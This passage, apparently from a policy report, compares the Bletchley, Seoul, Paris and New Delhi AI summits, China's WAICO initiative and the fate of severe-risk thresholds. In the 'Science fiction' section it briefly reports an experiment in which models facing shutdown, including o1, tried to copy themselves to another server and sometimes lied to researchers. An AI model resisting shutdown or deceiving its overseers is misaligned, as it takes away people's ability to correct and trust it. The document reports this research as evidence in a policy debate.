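On a generous view, China's signature showed that it was willing to work within a process hosted by a European country. Zhang's rank supports this, as does the choice of Paris for the launch of CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues saw the association as a sign that China would discuss frontier AI outside the UN, the forum it usually prefers. Two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, and Baidu and Lenovo joined a new French-led coalition on sustainable AI. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it adds that compliance was patchy worldwide.

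On a more cynical view, China gained standing because the United States stayed out, and gave up little in return. Chinese state media made use of the American refusal to sign. Two days after the summit, *China pursues AI development benefiting all* (Cao, 2025), a front-page article in China Daily's global edition, cited analysts who thought the American absence gave Xi's own initiative "greater relevance".

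The cynical view explains how China used its signature better than it explains why China came. In May 2024, Beijing could not have known that the United States would refuse to sign. It also raised the rank of its envoy before the refusal was official, although American officials already looked unlikely to sign. According to Geopolitechs, the open quarrel between Washington and Brussels surprised some Chinese participants, who had assumed the two were aligned on AI safety. A few saw an opening for cooperation with the EU, but most doubted it because of the deep differences between China and Europe.

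China could have had both motives, since cooperation is more attractive when it demands little. Its later conduct is better evidence of which mattered more. We would expect Beijing to put effort into what the summit had started if it saw Paris as a process worth developing, and into organisations of its own if it mostly wanted the standing.

### Paris or Shanghai

In July 2025, at the Shanghai conference listed in the Paris statement, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai (CGTN, *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance*, 2025). China also published a 13-point plan for global AI governance. Basu notes that the plan described the UN as the "main channel" and supported the Global Digital Compact. This was consistent with the Paris statement, but also with China's earlier statements.

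CnAISDA also took part in the Shanghai conference. Chinese companies renewed an earlier set of domestic safety promises under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more attention to frontier risks. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek, which had signed the earlier version, was missing from the new one.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, a year after it was proposed. Eight more joined soon afterwards. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, traces the idea behind WAICO to Xi's 2023 initiative. That initiative, which predated the Paris summit, stressed national sovereignty and AI as a public good.

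SESEC's list of WAICO's 37 members includes only eight of the 57 other countries that signed the Paris statement: Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Senegal, Serbia and South Africa. India and every EU member, including France, are absent. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela are members, though none of them signed in Paris. China brought this group together and did not have to share the lead with a European host.

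WAICO is also hard to reconcile with the Paris clause on avoiding duplication, which did not stop China from creating it. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO is independent of the UN. Its work on building capacity overlaps with that of the UN and of the public-interest platform launched in Paris. China can answer that supporting the UN is one of WAICO's stated priorities and that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. Basu expected China to use the organisation to agree positions with its partners before taking them to the UN.

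WAICO's appeal was still uncertain. In May 2026, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions, though many used its technology and attended its training courses. The 29 signatures two months later weakened his point. But Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that she would not be convinced until a broader range of countries joined. She regards WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI.

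Xi opened the 2026 conference, which he had never before attended in person. In his speech (Xi, 2026, *Full text*), he listed China's contributions to AI governance: his 2023 initiative, the UN resolution on capacity-building, two Chinese plans for international cooperation and WAICO. He did not mention Paris, Bletchley or any other AI summit. This omission would mean little by itself, because leaders promote their own projects at their own conferences, but it fits with where China had been putting its effort. He called for AI that was "people-centered" and under human control, and did not use the phrase "human rights".

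But Xi was more direct about danger than Zhang had been in Paris. He called for early warning and emergency response systems, and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, told DigiChina that this was Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. She was not sure he meant what Western safety researchers mean, because Chinese officials also use "control" to refer to political control and to keeping technology in Chinese hands.

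China stayed involved in the summits and maintained its relationship with France. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. During Macron's state visit to China in December 2025, the two governments issued the *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2025). The statement lists their May 2024 AI declaration among earlier bilateral texts but does not include the Paris statement.

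Beijing therefore built mainly on its own forums. The main exception is CnAISDA, which debuted in Paris and was designed to work with foreign institutes. France gave China a respected place to present it and a text that China could sign without changing any policy. There is little sign that France persuaded China to accept anything it would otherwise have refused. Xi's plans for the next five years include 5,000 training places for developing countries and AI cooperation centres with six international groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, but not with the EU.

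## How much of AI risk was left on the Paris agenda

At the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe AI risk ready before the Paris summit. The United States, Britain, France and India all signed the ministers' text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The Paris statement contains no such proposals and, as Transformer pointed out, no plan for developing them later.

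### The missing thresholds

To set a risk threshold, governments would pick an AI ability that worries them, such as helping terrorists make a chemical weapon, agree on how to test models for it, and decide in advance which results call for extra safeguards. The Seoul ministers had begun this work by suggesting that a model be judged by its capabilities and tendencies, by how well its safeguards withstand attack, and by the setting in which people would use it. They also planned to share test data and write common testing guidelines through their safety institutes.

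In the UK Government's press release from Seoul, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". CSIS reports that many of the companies had done what they promised by the time of the Paris summit. The governments' Paris statement showed no comparable progress.

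The Seoul promise was only an "ambition", and the ministers didn't say who would draft the proposals, so France was not solely to blame. But the hosts had said in the AI Action Summit's press kit that the summit would address the serious risks from malicious use of AI and "take stock of existing voluntary safety and security commitments" by the leading companies.

The main programme appears to have included little of that stocktaking. Campos and Touzet complained that it left out follow-up from the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul. According to CSIS, none of these companies presented its framework at the summit, and they used the stage to show off new products instead. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on the frameworks, and on emerging security threats, in hotels around Paris.

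### The safety report and the side events

The Seoul ministers had also looked forward to the final version of the International AI Safety Report before the French summit, and the scientists finished it in time. Yoshua Bengio led a team of 96 experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, said the report was inspired by the UN's climate science panel and would inform the discussions in Paris.

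Bengio presented the findings at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university, on the Thursday before the summit. *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, a news agency story in the Malaysian newspaper The Sun, describes how he sorted the dangers by the state of the evidence. Fake and misleading content was already a widely acknowledged problem. Proof was "steadily appearing" that AI could help with biological attacks and cyberattacks, while loss of control was a longer-term fear.

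Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer both say the report was discussed in a "back room" at the summit. Both were hostile to the summit, but CSIS similarly describes Bengio as "omnipresent at the side events" and safety as far from prominent. A summary by AI for Good, *AI Action Summit report*, offers a kinder explanation, that the safety report was "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". The contrast is odd, because the scientists had summarised evidence, not drafted rules, and anyone building safety tools needs to know which dangers the tools are for.

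But Ó hÉigeartaigh goes too far in claiming that the organisers had "excised" risk. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) that one official track dealt with the safety report, the companies' commitments and the network of safety institutes. The network also held its second meeting during the summit. CSIS counted around 100 side events over about ten days, some of them on loss of human control. The Future of Life Institute backed the launch of Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness, a platform for mapping major AI risks.

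Officials and researchers were still working on severe risks that week, but the leaders included none of this work in their statement. The official work was also poorly suited to bringing Washington and Beijing together, because the United States was a founding member of the network of safety institutes and China was not a member.

### "Science fiction"

China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) quotes Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, as saying at the opening ceremony that it was "high time" to leave science fiction behind and turn to the practical uses of AI. She had used nearly the same phrase in the summit's press kit, and Campos and Touzet saw banners in the Grand Palais that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

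Transformer reported that Bouverot had dismissed catastrophic risks in general as science fiction for which there was "no evidence". Her remark about evidence was narrower. In an interview before the summit, she said there was no evidence at that time of a risk that AI would escape human control. The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation* also quotes her telling the news agency AFP that the organisers did not want to talk "only about the risks". That doesn't explain why the statement named so few risks, though few people would object to the aim itself.

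Even the narrower claim was doubtful in February 2025. In its response to the summit, Anthropic said its research had found significant evidence that models can deceive users and pursue unintended goals, even when their training looks harmless. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a safety lab, reported an experiment in which leading models faced being shut down in a fictional scenario. Some, including OpenAI's o1, tried and failed to copy themselves to a new server, and sometimes lied when researchers asked why. Such experiments showed that models could behave in worrying ways under test conditions, but not that one could escape in practice.

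### Investment and lighter rules

Investment took up much of the agenda that had gone to safety at Bletchley. Macron's €109 billion was private money for AI infrastructure in France, according to Torchio and Tasin. Most of von der Leyen's €200 billion was private too. European companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the Commission's InvestAI plan added €50 billion. The private money would be spent over five years, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). Some accounts put the public share at €58 billion, which Campos and Touzet say includes the EU's "AI factories" programme.

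Commission President von der Leyen said Europe's brand of open innovation needed to be "supercharged", and that "this is why this is an AI Action Summit" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

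OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings, government leaders were more interested in getting huge data centres built in their countries than in discussing safety. These meetings may not reflect the leaders' overall priorities, because OpenAI had just announced a $500 billion infrastructure project and was an obvious company to ask about data centres. The leaders may have raised other subjects elsewhere.

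The French and European leaders also promised lighter rules. DFRLab reports that Macron said Europe would "simplify" its approach and had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". CSIS noted that when he described a European model for AI, he spoke of protecting intellectual property, creativity and children but left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, the ideas on which the EU had based its policy since 2020.

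In the same week, the Commission moved to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim compensation. American businesses had criticised the proposal, according to Tasioulas and colleagues. Torchio and Tasin thought that withdrawing it was a mistake and that Europe should stand its ground on regulation.

However, the AI Act, including its rules on powerful models, remained law in the EU, and experts were drafting a code of practice to go with it. Campos and Touzet found "promising advances" in the first drafts on how companies should manage the risks of frontier AI. Europe was thus developing detailed ideas about severe risk for its own market, while France left the subject out of the statement it offered other countries.

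### What the critics wanted

Bengio wrote on X that, according to the science, the major risks of AI were close enough that world leaders had to take them "much more seriously", and that the summit had missed the opportunity to do so. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, read the leaked draft and called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer.

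Dario Amodei of Anthropic had more practical demands. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure, partly through outside evaluators, whether models could assist cyberattacks, contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or act dangerously on their own. Anthropic had published its own safety plan in 2023, so such rules would have required less new work from it than from a rival without one. Both the French AI commission and JD Vance suspected this sort of self-interest behind calls for safety rules. But a rule isn't wrong just because a company benefits from it, and outside evaluation would also have exposed Anthropic's own models to scrutiny.

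The Future of Life Institute asked countries not to sign the statement because it considered the text extremely vague and lacking in ambition, according to CSIS. Before the summit, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, had hoped that France would lead. He told AFP that there was "a big fork in the road" in Paris.

The Ada Lovelace Institute was less concerned with catastrophe than with accountability. Its director, Gaia Marcus, told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and offered "no tools to ensure tech companies are held accountable for harms". She also saw a growing gap between the safety the public expects and what governments are doing to regulate AI. She credited the summit for two initiatives, the Coalition for Sustainable AI and the new foundation for public-interest AI, provided that the foundation gets enough support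 and stays independent.

These criticisms also came from people who do not fear human extinction. Stanford HAI, in *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, described worries about AI consciousness and free will as science fiction, but objected that safety had become "an afterthought". The newspaper columnist Parmy Olson, in *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, found almost nothing in the final statement's 799 words that would make the technology safer.

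### The case for a wider agenda

Defenders of the summit answer that Bletchley had defined risk too narrowly. AI can put people out of work, use a lot of energy, widen the gap between rich and poor countries and violate people's rights, even if no system escapes human control. Christy Hoffman, the head of UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, said in remarks prepared for the summit that even modest projections had AI displacing "many millions" of workers within five years, Axios reports.

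Tasioulas and colleagues give the most careful version of this defence. They called the Paris statement "a welcome shift away" from safety rhetoric centred on existential threats, because it reflected common concerns about sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and, above all, work. They argued that if AI is to be good for workers, governments need strong competition law, incentives for technology that makes workers more productive without replacing them, and unions with a say in how employers use AI. They thought this would mean giving up "AI safety as an overarching rubric for regulation".

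The objection has some merit. A model could pass every safety test for weapons knowledge and still help a few companies dominate an economy. Safety thresholds would not have addressed that risk, and the Paris statement at least opposed market concentration.

But it did little more than oppose it. Tasioulas and colleagues said that the Trump administration's promise of "pro-worker AI" would mean little without concrete commitments to workers. The Paris statement also lacks such commitments, since its main measure on work was a network of observatories to study the subject. Ó hÉigeartaigh also found discussion of present-day harms "notably muted". Meanwhile, the EU was dropping a liability law that dealt with the kind of everyday harm the wider agenda was supposed to cover.

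The better evidence in the summit's defence comes from outside the statement. Mike Bracken, of the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that the events that matter are "the ones that result in institutions, money, change and delivery". He thought the public-interest foundation and the sustainability coalition were far more important than the statement. Müller and Spielkamp, who run the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, wrote in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that the debate about making AI itself sustainable had entered international politics "to stay", although their group was otherwise sceptical of the summit's billion-dollar promises.

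The summit widened the discussion, but it could have done so without leaving severe risks out of the statement. The Seoul ministers had covered energy use, retraining, small businesses, linguistic diversity and help for developing countries in the same text as chemical weapons and AI systems that evade human oversight. They wrote of guarding against "the full spectrum of AI risks". Bengio also supported spreading the benefits of AI more widely.

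### Was silence the price of a wide coalition?

A political argument for what France did is that it had to drop severe risks to get so many countries to sign. Pouget had written in 2024 that many countries worried most about missing out on AI, so a message of openness and innovation would inspire them more than a focus on future risks. The summit was also much bigger than Bletchley, and CSIS thinks this made consensus much more difficult.

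More than twice as many countries signed in Paris as had signed the ministers' text in Seoul, which gives this argument some support. But Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda signed both, even though the Seoul text promised work on thresholds. Pouget's point is a good reason to offer such countries something on access and investment, but it doesn't show that they would have refused a paragraph on biological weapons.

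China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, so it could probably have accepted similar wording again. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* reports that Fu Ying stressed the need to work together on managing AI's risks. But China had not signed the Seoul text, and France might have lost China's signature by including a paragraph on common thresholds.

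Leaving severe risks out of the statement did not persuade the United States to sign it, even though the Americans had reportedly insisted that it not mention existential risk. Britain, the other major government that refused to sign, gave the omission as part of its reason, complaining that the text included too little about security.

France's priorities explain the silence better than its partners' demands do. Its AI commission had played down the gravest risks a year earlier, and Bouverot, who helped lead that commission, then organised the summit. An early draft had promised to monitor the Seoul commitments, so another government may have asked for the weaker language, but no published account identifies one. A firmer text might have lost some signatures, but there is no evidence that it would have lost many.

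### What a common frame would have needed

A common frame on AI risk would have had to name the dangers and give governments a way to recognise them. The three summits can be compared on both counts:

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers singled out | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, evading human oversight | Information integrity |
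| Thresholds for severe risk | None | Proposals hoped for before Paris | None |
| Shared testing | Left mostly to each country | Common guidelines and shared test data planned | None |
| Scientific report | Governments agreed to support it | Final version expected before Paris | Not mentioned |
| United States signed | Yes | Yes | No |
| China signed | Yes | No | Yes |

The Bletchley text was the only one that both the United States and China signed, and it named dangers but included little about what governments would do together. The content of the texts may not explain who signed them, because the American government had changed by 2025 and China's reasons for staying out of the Seoul text are unknown. Still, the Paris negotiators could have begun with the dangers that both countries had already acknowledged.

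The governments in Paris would not have had to settle the argument about human extinction to agree on a passage about AI risk. The Seoul ministers had written of "severe" risks, without using the word "existential", and gave examples that a government could test for. Taken literally, the reported American conditions for the Paris text would not have ruled out a paragraph on terrorists using AI to make chemical weapons, though the new administration might still have rejected it as a step towards regulation.

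Misuse by terrorists and criminals was probably the most promising place to start. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that no leading nation wants powerful models that such groups could use to disrupt critical infrastructure or commit large-scale fraud. China, the United States and Britain also have far more digital infrastructure to protect than any criminal organisation, so they could gain from sharing ways to secure models against attack, even while competing to build better ones.

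Next, the governments would have needed evidence that they all accepted, and the safety report was the obvious candidate. Agreeing to use it as a starting point would not have bound anyone to a policy. Agreeing on thresholds and tests would have been harder, because a country that shares its test results may reveal what its best models can do. Amodei, for example, wanted better measurement of global security risks, but he also wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries and control the supply of chips. Beijing would have had little reason to trust a testing system designed with that second aim in mind.

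Even so, the two sides' experts had fairly similar views on thresholds. The early warning thresholds that the Chinese safety association proposed in Paris resembled what ministers had promised in Seoul, but the official statement included neither.

It may have been a mistake to put all this in a single text. Campos and Touzet favoured an Oxford report's idea of splitting future summits into two tracks, one on frontier AI and the other, with a larger group, on public-interest uses. If that failed, they suggested a new forum, with the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear technology as a model. Governments met there at the height of the Cold War to share technical knowledge about civilian uses, which drew attention to nuclear safety and helped create a lasting international forum. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also favoured separate talks, warned that another summit trying to combine severe risks with growth,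 inclusion and present-day harms would produce "watered down outputs" on every subject.

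## Whether the host made the difference, judged by the New Delhi summit of 2026

A year after Paris, India won the signatures that France had failed to get. The United States, China and the United Kingdom all endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were still in power, so the summit offers a comparison that the arguments about Paris had lacked, between two hosts dealing with the same governments in Washington and Beijing. The comparison is imperfect because India also presented a different text.

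Narendra Modi had announced the New Delhi summit while in Paris, according to *About the Summit*, a page from his government's IndiaAI programme. India organised it around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups on subjects such as skills, science and access to computing power. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Carnegie India, reports 22 heads of state or government, delegations from more than 100 countries and attendance of about 600,000. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports about half that many registered delegates.

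Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, thought that the New Delhi summit, like the Paris one, was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for its host as a place for diplomacy. Companies announced more than $200 billion of AI investment in India.

### The late release and the growing list

On Friday 20 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected at least 70 signatories to the New Delhi Declaration and would release the text the next day. Many people had expected it that Friday, but it came out late on Saturday, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026).

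By then the declaration had 88 endorsers, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. One essay by Singh and colleagues counts 92 countries plus the EU and the fund, which includes those two twice.

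India probably used the extra day to collect endorsements, not to change the wording. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft sent to national officials on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version, which corrects a few grammatical errors and fills in the list of countries. Negotiators could have reopened the text and then restored it. The EU used the same written procedure as for the Paris text, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). So officials had settled the terms before the leaders arrived in New Delhi, as they had in Paris.

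The list of endorsers includes all 27 EU members and every G7 country. It also includes both Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran, which suggests that endorsing the text required little of anyone. Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia endorsed it after signing at Bletchley but not in Paris. Djibouti, Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand had signed in Paris but are not on the list. Nobody seems to have treated their absence as a diplomatic defeat for India.

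### The two texts compared

The Paris statement, as the Prime Minister of Canada published it, and the declaration on the Indian ministry's website differ most on governance and risk:

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National sovereignty | Countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies" | Cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" |
| Voluntary measures | Notes the voluntary commitments of earlier summits | "Voluntary" ten times, "non-binding" three times |
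| International governance | A priority, with a commitment to two new UN bodies | No mention of governance or the UN |
| Safety | A paragraph on "Trust and Safety" | A paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI" |
| Named risks | Information integrity | None |
| Inclusion | In the title and the priorities | Word absent, aims of wider access kept |
| Sustainability | In the title and the priorities | Word absent, support for energy-efficient AI kept |
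| Human rights | AI should be "human rights based" | Absent |

Both texts left governments free to make their own policy, but the Indian drafters were more careful to say so. They labelled almost every project in the declaration "voluntary", including a charter on spreading AI more widely, a collection of successful uses of AI and a set of principles on retraining workers. The endorsers mostly just "take note" of these projects.

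The United States accepted some language about working together in the New Delhi text, which calls for "further international cooperation" and for companies and civil society to take part. The best-documented American objection to the Paris statement had been its multilateralism. The New Delhi text suggests that the objection was narrower, to governance and the UN rather than to cooperation itself.

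The paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI" is slightly longer than the safety paragraph in Paris, though both have three sentences. The endorsers describe secure and trustworthy AI as the foundation of public trust. They recognise the importance of security, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks", as well as a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice. They do not name any dangers or mention the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. An article for CEPA points out that neither "risk" nor "safety" appears in the declaration.

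Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. Word counts are a crude measure, since governments can mention safety often and promise nothing, but the statements' substance on safety declined too.

India had planned to use both "safe" and "inclusion". IndiaAI lists working groups on "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", and the "Inclusion" title still appears in a backgrounder that the government's Press Information Bureau wrote shortly before the summit. In the declaration, the titles became "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". DGA Group says that negotiators also changed the name of the "AI Safety Commons" to the "Trusted AI Commons", and that outside pressure appears to have softened parts of the text.

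DGA Group does not say where the pressure came from. Washington seems the most likely source, because the changes closely match its reported objections to the Paris text. Other governments may have asked for them too, or India may have made some of them unprompted after seeing what had happened to France.

### Whether the word "inclusive" had been the obstacle

Modi made inclusivity a central theme of his address, and Perrigo saw government posters all over Delhi declaring that "For India, AI stands for ALL INCLUSIVE". The word "inclusive" is not in the declaration, though some accounts use it to describe the text. Nolan describes principles of "inclusive, human-centric AI development", and an essay in the Carnegie India collection refers to "voluntary, inclusive, and ethical AI governance". Of the adjectives in these two descriptions, only "voluntary" comes from the declaration.

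Many of the aims behind the word remained in the New Delhi text. Its endorsers want all of humanity to share in the benefits of AI. They also want cheaper access so that every country can "develop, adopt and deploy" the technology, which they hope will "uplift all sections of society". The Trump administration endorsed all this, so it did not object in principle to a text about sharing AI with poorer countries. This partly supports the theory that vocabulary was a real problem in Paris.

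However, India gave up part of its original idea when it replaced "inclusion" with "access". Its programme had defined inclusion as designing AI around "the diverse needs, identities, and experiences of all users", which is close to what JD Vance had attacked in Paris as a social agenda. Access mostly means getting the technology to people, and American companies have plenty of it to sell.

The drafters removed references to governance and the UN along with the word "inclusive", so it is impossible to know whether the United States would have signed a text that dropped the word but kept the UN bodies, or one that did the reverse.

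### What the United States told the summit

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. On Friday he told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). The next day, India published the declaration, which named the United States.

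He gave reasons that help explain the refusal in Paris. He complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had supported, kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He also said that "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" became excuses for bureaucracy and centralised control. American officials had never objected on the record to the Paris text, so his speech is the best official support for press reports that the UN, the environment and inclusion had put them off. But he spoke a year later, and the administration's views may have hardened by then.

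Kratsios recalled Vance's speech with approval and made much the same argument. He welcomed the summits' move from safety to action and then to impact, but wondered whether the change was more than "cosmetic". He also told governments that serving their own people did not mean joining "purely symbolic" international efforts. The United States still endorsed the declaration, which is open to the same criticism.

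Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation even as it rejects binding rules and new international bodies. This fits both the speech and the signature. The opportunity is small, because such cooperation leaves each government free to do what it already planned.

The United States used the New Delhi summit mainly to promote AI exports. Kratsios announced financing to help developing countries buy American AI, a plan to include partner countries' own AI companies in the export packages, and volunteers to help put the systems to use. The White House press release *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls American AI "the gold standard", the phrase Vance had used in Paris.

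He presented this as a route to "AI sovereignty", meaning that countries should own and use the best technology available rather than try to build everything themselves. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, found that other governments used the word differently. India meant building its own capability, and France meant independence from concentrated technological power. All of them, and China, could therefore easily endorse the clause on "respecting national sovereignty", which hid a disagreement about whether countries should depend on American technology.

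### A small Chinese delegation

China sent Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology. IAPS found the Chinese presence much more muted than in Paris, with a smaller delegation, fewer speeches and few announcements. Chen repeated China's support for cooperation on AI governance, praised open-source models and promoted the next World AI Conference in Shanghai. One participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent".

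China's small delegation is usually explained by the summit falling in the same week as Chinese New Year, though IAPS offers this only as a possible reason. Another possible reason is that Beijing had little to gain from making a rival's summit look important. Perrigo describes India as China's "strategic adversary". The envoy's rank was not unusual, since China had also sent a vice-minister of science and technology to Bletchley. Paris was the exception, with a vice-premier leading the delegation.

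India therefore did better than France at collecting signatures but worse at getting senior officials from both powers to attend. China appeared to make a concession by endorsing a text that does not mention the UN, which it usually wants at the centre of AI governance, though it could keep promoting the UN elsewhere. There is no sign that Chinese and American officials bargained with each other over the declaration.

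The signatures did not bring agreement on AI risk any closer. DGA Group found that biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events but hardly at all in the leaders' public discussions. It saw no concrete progress on common standards or tests beyond the Trusted AI Commons, which had yet to launch publicly. Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and the governments again left it out of their declaration. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the American delegation's position ruled out.

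Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian company Sarvam AI, also made voluntary commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test them better in neglected languages. The companies' commitments in Seoul had been much stricter, although IAPS notes that several companies had yet to publish the safety plans they had promised. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed risks such as loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

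### The four summits together

| Summit and host | Date | US president | US signed | China signed | AI risk in the main texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park: Britain | 1–2 November 2023 | Biden | Yes | Yes | Possible catastrophic harm, with cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control named |
| Seoul: South Korea and Britain | 21–22 May 2024 | Biden | Yes | No | Plans for thresholds on severe risk |
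| Paris: France, with India | 10–11 February 2025 | Trump | No | Yes | One short paragraph, with only information integrity named |
| New Delhi: India | 16–21 February 2026 | Trump | Yes | Yes | None named |

China's "no" in Seoul is not necessarily a refusal, since it is unclear whether anyone asked it to sign.

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley text in 2023, which had the strongest language about danger in the series, and the New Delhi text in 2026, which had the weakest. They did not both sign the Paris text in 2025, even though it left out strong language about danger. None of the three texts committed governments to much joint action.

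There are at least five explanations for why India succeeded where France had failed:

- **The host.** India was more acceptable to both powers than a European country.
- **The wording.** India left out the terms that Washington disliked.
- **The government in Washington.** Trump's administration was less willing than Biden's to sign such texts.
- **Relations with the host.** Washington wanted to please India in 2026 more than it had wanted to please France in 2025.
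- **The low cost of signing.** The declaration required so little that nobody had a reason to refuse.

The host's identity can't fully explain whether the United States and China both signed, because Britain and India each helped lead one summit where both signed and one where they didn't. Britain, a European country, got both signatures at Bletchley, but China signed nothing at the Seoul summit that Britain later co-hosted. The United States did not sign in Paris, where India was co-chair, but both countries signed in New Delhi. The four summits don't rule out the narrower claim that an EU member would struggle with this American administration, because France is the only EU member to have hosted.

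The Trump administration refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi, so the change of government in Washington does not by itself explain the different outcomes either. The change may still have affected which words Washington objected to. In May 2024, the Biden administration endorsed a ministers' statement in Seoul with "Inclusivity" in its title, and nine months later the Trump administration reportedly objected to the same vocabulary. The new administration also had little time to prepare for Paris. By the New Delhi summit, it had published its AI Action Plan and had an export programme to advertise, so it may have been more comfortable signing.

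American relations with India were improving at a good time for the summit. On 20 February, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries working to secure their supply chains for computer chips and other critical technology. Newsday (2026) reported that this signalled a reset after quarrels over tariffs and India's purchases of Russian oil. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, thought it would help renew a technology relationship that had suffered in 2025.

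The two governments also signed a bilateral statement on AI that day, pledging "a global approach to AI that is unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* reports that they rejected the "paralysis of fear".

Refusing to sign India's declaration would have embarrassed a partner that the United States had recruited to Pax Silica only the day before. In Paris, by contrast, Vance had used his speech to attack European laws. But no published account reports that India joined Pax Silica in exchange for an American signature. Good relations with the host also seem not to have been essential, since China endorsed the declaration even though India, its rival, had just joined a group that Nolan describes as an effort to counter China's AI industry.

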